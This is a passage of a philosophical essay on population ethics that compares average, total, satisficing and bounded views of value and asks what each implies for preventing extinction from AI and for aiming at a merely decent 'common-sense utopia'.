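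The average view can also favour creating miserable people because others are even more miserable. In one of Parfit's examples, tyrants torture most of humanity and promise to torture any new children slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children. Most philosophers find this absurd, but Mogensen reports a survey in which people who compared concrete populations tended to agree with the average view. People asked about the idea in the abstract tended to reject it, though only mildly. The objection matters here if the background population consists of suffering animals, because much of the case for survival could then rest on adding lives that are bad, but less bad than the animals' lives.

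A third objection is that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians shouldn't affect whether a couple today ought to have a child. It seems just as irrelevant to whether we should prevent extinction. But on the average view, if past humans had averaged 4 instead of 10, the long future at 5 would have been better than extinction instead of worse. A defender can insist that the past matters, or can average only the people our choices can affect.

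Leaving the dead out of the average also causes problems, as Tarsney and Thomas show with an example like this one. Alice can create a person with welfare 0 who will die soon, or a person at −1 who will live later. Ben will then create either one person at 6 or three people at 5. Both want the highest average, but neither counts people who are already dead. If Alice creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and create the one at 6, so the average for Alice, who counts both, will be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will count that person and create the three at 5, because this gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. So Alice creates the person at −1, although the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have been better by both their standards.

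Robert Nozick's utility monster is less of a problem for the conclusions about AI. On the average view, a world with one person at welfare 51 is better than a world with 10¹⁶ people at welfare 50. But 100 billion people have already lived, so nobody can choose a world with only one person in it, and adding one person at welfare 51 would barely change the average.

Many people adopt the average view to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with wonderful lives there is a better, much larger one whose lives are barely worth living. But if there is a large background population at welfare 0, adding enough people with barely worthwhile lives raises the average more than adding a smaller number with wonderful lives. So these people can't rely on past animals to make extinction overwhelmingly important without accepting a conclusion very close to the one they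 wanted to avoid.

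## A decent future that falls far short of the best

Suppose AI does what people ask of it, nobody seizes power, and humanity stays in the solar system. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a future like this "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or conscious machine suffers.

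On the total view, common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the value that the future could hold. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so a civilisation that did equally well around every star would contain 10²² times as much welfare. A permanent common-sense utopia would even fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because it would drastically cut humanity's potential. Someone who holds the total view should prefer a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the best possible future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most other people would refuse that gamble. They can argue that we have no duty to bring about the best outcome, or that it is not so much better than common-sense utopia.

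### When an outcome is good enough

Economists first used "satisficing" to mean saving time by ending a search once you find an adequate option. The philosopher Michael Slote turned it into a moral view in 1984. In one of his examples, you aren't hungry after a good lunch, but you would enjoy a free chocolate bar nearby. If we must always do what is best, you act wrongly by not getting it, which is hard to believe.

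Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, points out that "good enough" can mean either above some fixed level or reasonably close to the best available. Other philosophers instead limit how much a person has to give up. These three limits have very different implications for people who already live in common-sense utopia.

| Limit | What we must do | What people in common-sense utopia must do |
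|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Bring the outcome up to a fixed level, such as a decent life for everyone | Nothing more |
| Comparative | Achieve a reasonable share of the best outcome, such as half | Settle about half the stars within reach, if value is total welfare |
| Personal cost | Do the most good we can without giving up more than a set amount | Settle the stars if the cost to them is low enough |

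Common-sense utopia counts as a success only under the absolute threshold. Hurka also finds this threshold more plausible than the comparative one, because a comparative threshold would let you relieve only part of someone's intense pain even when you could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything.

But he thinks an absolute threshold suits happiness better than it suits achievement. Someone with Einstein's talent could pass any ordinary threshold for achievement with very little effort, yet would still seem to have reason to develop that talent further. Common-sense utopia is good enough if what matters is that people are happy, but someone who cares about knowledge and art for their own sake, or about humanity fulfilling its potential, has less reason to stop there.

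Extinction and a permanent tyranny whose subjects are miserable both fall below any plausible threshold, so the weak claim holds for a satisficer. An absolute threshold doesn't make the duty to prevent these disasters less demanding at first. Hurka notes that if the world will stay below the threshold whatever you do, you must improve it as much as you can, just as a maximizer would. No single donor can lift the world above the threshold, so satisficing demands as much of donors as maximizing does until others have brought the world close to it. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, also denies that satisficing is less demanding than maximizing.

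A satisficer also needs to decide how likely a good enough outcome has to be. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A satisficer could adopt a similar rule with a lower standard for the outcome, but would then have to keep reducing the risk from AI for as long as any remained. If a 99.9% chance of a decent future is good enough, the duty to reduce the risk ends sooner, but the remaining 0.1% risk of extinction still means eight million expected deaths.

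### Making things worse for no reason

Suppose an aligned AI is about to turn a decent future into a wonderful one without making anyone worse off, and an engineer switches it off out of spite. The future is still decent, so satisficing consequentialism with an absolute threshold permits this. Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that every version of the view is flawed because it lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

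In a more violent example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander named Bob so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob achieves about 90% of the possible good. If 90% is good enough, you may murder him even though the sandbag would have saved everyone.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, replies that we should limit how much burden a person must bear, rather than how good an outcome they must bring about. On his view, an act is permissible if every alternative that would do more good is both more burdensome than the act itself and beyond an acceptable burden. Victor acts wrongly because leaving the AI on would have been no harder for him.

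Chappell measures the burden in willpower instead of money or welfare. If you set up a large donation to charity while sleepwalking, letting it go through would cost you as much as deciding to make it, but may take much less willpower, so it can more easily be morally required.

This view also restricts people who do more than they have to. In Joe Horton's example, a collapsing building is about to crush two children, and you can save one or both, but either way your arms will be crushed. You may refuse to help, but if you help, you must save both. By the same reasoning, a donor who gives more than duty requires must give the extra where it does the most good.

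Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, finds this view too strict in small matters, because it implies that taking your mother to your favourite restaurant is wrong if she would slightly prefer another. His main objection is that the view still permits murder. Suppose that pushing the sandbag takes slightly more effort than shooting Bob, and that both take more effort than morality can demand. Shooting Bob is then the best you can do at that level of effort, so the view permits it.

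Chappell does say that the limit should rise when a little more effort would do far more good. Slater argues that such repairs either leave some terrible acts permissible or make the view too demanding again. Slater's objection seems right for any theory that judges acts only by effort and results. The simplest solution is to add a right not to be killed and a rule against preventing good for no reason. The resulting theory is less elegant, but it rules out Bob's murder, Victor's spite and a reckless launch of superintelligence, while still allowing people in common-sense utopia to stay at home.

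Even if we have no duty to improve on a decent future, we may still have reason to. *Deontic Pluralism* (2019) combines a maximizing account of what we have most reason to do with a satisficing account of what we are obliged to do. On this view, someone who helps a decent civilisation become a wonderful one does better than someone who rests, but the person who rests wrongs no one.

### How much the present generation must give up

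Thornley's case, in which the present generation can make its own lives barely worth living to raise the chance of 10¹⁷ wonderful later ones, shows why people want such limits. On the total view, the sacrifice is a duty if it raises that chance by more than 8 billion divided by 10¹⁷, which is 8 in 100 million. (Thornley prints 8 in 10 million, both here and in the version where people divide like amoebae, but his own figures give a tenth of that.)

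Letting people give extra weight to their own losses, as Samuel Scheffler proposed, does little to moderate this demand here. If each person may count their own loss a thousand times over, the sacrifice is still a duty when it raises the chance by at least 8 in 100,000. If they may count it a million times over, it is a duty when it raises the chance by at least 8 percentage points. The sacrifice is never required only if the weight exceeds 12.5 million.

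A fixed cap on sacrifice works better, but it is hard to set. Slater cites Elizabeth Ashford's example, in which morality may require you to hack off your own leg with a blunt machete. A cap high enough to allow for that would hardly protect anyone from ordinary demands. We might accept a high cap in emergencies, when a sacrifice is certain to save people in front of us, and a much lower one when it has only a tiny chance of bringing about a vast future.

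Some cap of this kind fits most people's judgements better than either the pure total view or a hard person-affecting view. Thornley describes a case he credits to a referee, in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no later generations unless you scratch your finger, which hurts slightly. On a hard view, you must not scratch it. Someone who accepts the total view's ranking of outcomes but caps the sacrifice you can be required to make can say that you must scratch your finger but wouldn't have to ruin your life to bring about later generations.

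Caps on required sacrifice are also easier to defend here than for global poverty. Chappell mentions David Sobel's point that a moral theory that requires less of the rich leaves the poor with a heavier burden. If the present generation declines a sacrifice and humanity later dies out, the people who would have lived afterward never exist to bear a burden. The people killed in the extinction do bear one, but their deaths matter on every view.

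A cap on required giving changes how much people must give more than where they should give it. Suppose Mia ranks outcomes by total welfare but thinks nobody has to give away more than a tenth of their income. If alignment work does the most good per dollar, her whole tenth should still go to it. She can therefore accept the strong claim as a claim about priorities, but not as a demand for everything she has.

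Policies that demand large sacrifices are different. If sacrifice is capped, the total view can no longer require waiting 29 years to launch superintelligence, during which about 1.8 billion people would die. Ord's limits on what the state may demand would similarly keep public budgets from growing too large. Mia therefore has more reason to support safety research, audits and short delays, which require very little sacrifice from most people.

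### A ceiling on value

Someone with a bounded view can keep the duty to do what is best and deny that the other stars would add much. A simple curve with a ceiling is

V = 1 − e^(−N/k)

where N is the number of good lives and k sets how quickly value approaches its maximum of 1. When N equals k, V is 0.63, and when N is five times k, V is 0.993. If k is 100 billion, common-sense utopia reaches 99% of the maximum within about five lifetimes, and filling the rest of the universe adds less than 1%.

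How bad extinction would be depends on k and on whether people who have already died count. About 100 billion people have been born so far. People alive today are roughly halfway through their lives, so if they all died now, they would lose the equivalent of four billion full lives. The table assumes humanity would come very close to the ceiling if it survived.

| Who counts | k | Share of maximum value lost to extinction now | Part of that loss due to present deaths |
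|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in history | 100 billion | 38% | 4% |
| Everyone in history | 4 billion | 4 in 100 billion | 63% |
| People alive now or later | 100 billion | 96% | 4% |
| People alive now or later | 4 billion | 37% | 63% |

Even though value has a ceiling, the loss of later generations outweighs present deaths unless k is below about 5.8 billion. This holds whether or not past people count.

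The second row is absurd. It implies that killing all eight billion people alive today would make almost no difference, because value was already so close to its ceiling before they were born. To avoid this, a bounded view must use a large k, leave out the past, or add a separate principle that killing people is wrong. It also has trouble with ordinary rescues. If humanity is going to have a long and happy future, one more good life adds next to nothing to the total, so saving a drowning child would barely matter unless we also owed something to the child.

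With k at 100 billion, the ceiling also nearly removes the demand for sacrifice in Thornley's case. If we count people alive now or later, and assume that humanity would otherwise certainly die out in a century, the present generation's sacrifice is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a long future by at least about 8 percentage points. On the total view, an increase about a million times smaller was enough.

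Bad futures are harder to fit into a bounded view of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support a vast number of people in excruciating pain. Making this society ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times bigger may not make it ten times better. If so, value is bounded above but not below. The worst possible future, with torment around all 10²² stars, would then be more than 10²² times as bad as common-sense utopia is good, and even a one in 10²² chance of it would make extinction preferable.

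Many people adopt a ceiling on value so that tiny chances of enormous happiness don't determine what they do. Without a floor as well, tiny chances of enormous misery will determine it instead. A floor would prevent this, but in a world already near the floor, torturing another trillion people would hardly count as making things worse. Having a floor and not having one are both unattractive, and a defender of the ceiling might do better to ignore tiny chances of either enormous happiness or enormous misery.

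### How hard the best future is to reach

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how close a surviving civilisation is likely to come to the best possible future. They call a moral view "easygoing" if, on that view, many likely futures are nearly as good as the best one, and "fussy" if very few are. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

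One reason is that the value of a future may be found by multiplying many factors together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose a civilisation scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02, so a single failure has ruined an otherwise excellent future. People in common-sense utopia might make such a mistake without noticing it. They might fill the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, when those things matter too. Or they might own conscious machines that enjoy their work but have a right to be free.

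If value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view, a civilisation has to use nearly everything within reach, in nearly the best way, to come close to the best future. A civilisation that used only the Milky Way would fall far short, because people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. The best uses of resources may also be far better than typical good ones. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

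MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views are fussy as well. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice value again grows in proportion to resources. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to humanity's own contribution.

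Even then, good and bad things might have separate curves. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. That is one star system's worth of misery, enough to cancel at least half the value of everything good. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, the view becomes easygoing, but it strangely implies that adding one happy star system to a universe in which joy and misery exactly balance would take that universe from worthless to nearly ideal.

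The argument about separate curves threatens common-sense utopia less than it seems to. A civilisation around one star that used 1% of its resources badly would create only a hundredth of the misery that one star system could produce, and would keep nearly all its value. On this view, a decent society is a success if it stays small, and the danger is that it will expand.

People may well hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and aim for it, or groups with different values might trade so that each gets most of what it wants. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his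 estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these considerations.

### Safety first, or something better?

The series compares reducing the risk of a future with almost no value to improving the future we get if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a future of almost no value, and the future is otherwise worth 10% of the best. Removing the risk completely adds 2% of the best future's value in expectation. Making the future as good as possible if we survive adds 72%, or 36 times as much. But if an easygoing view is right and the future is worth 80% of the best by default, each change adds 16%.

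These figures assume that each problem is solved completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill says he doesn't know how tractable it is to improve futures in which people survive, so he isn't confident that this work deserves priority over preventing catastrophe. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that he understates his case, because if value is a product of hundreds of factors, an average future might be 10²⁰ times worse than a near-best one. Work on improving the future could then be more important than work on survival, even if it hardly ever succeeds.

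That reply does not account for survival being one of the factors. Doubling any factor doubles the expected product, however many others there are. A 5% relative increase in the chance of survival therefore does as much good as a 5% relative increase in respect for conscious machines. Having many factors favors only work that improves many of them together, such as improving how society makes decisions.

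MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, meaning the worst future possible. The table shows how both options score on the essay's illustrative values, where the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0.

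| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

A satisficer who considers common-sense utopia good enough would also choose the safe option, because it gives a 95% chance of an acceptable future, compared with 70% for the ambitious option. Only the view without a ceiling or floor favours the ambitious option, which quadruples the risk of extinction. Someone unsure which view is right again has to compare units of value across views. Forethought finds that one reasonable method of comparison slightly favours the safe option and another strongly favours the ambitious one.

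The views also lead to different kinds of alignment work. For a satisficer, it may be enough that AI systems accept correction and that no small group controls them. MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values, and wants governments to prepare rules for settling space and for the rights of digital minds. A satisficer can support those projects if they prevent tyranny or suffering, but has no duty to pursue them merely because they could improve an already decent future.

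The loss to people living in such a future is easy to exaggerate. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still contain real joy, freedom and discoveries, which could far exceed everything humanity has achieved so far. Believers in the total view can accept this and still regret never reaching the other stars, but they have to explain why anybody should risk losing such a future to reach them.
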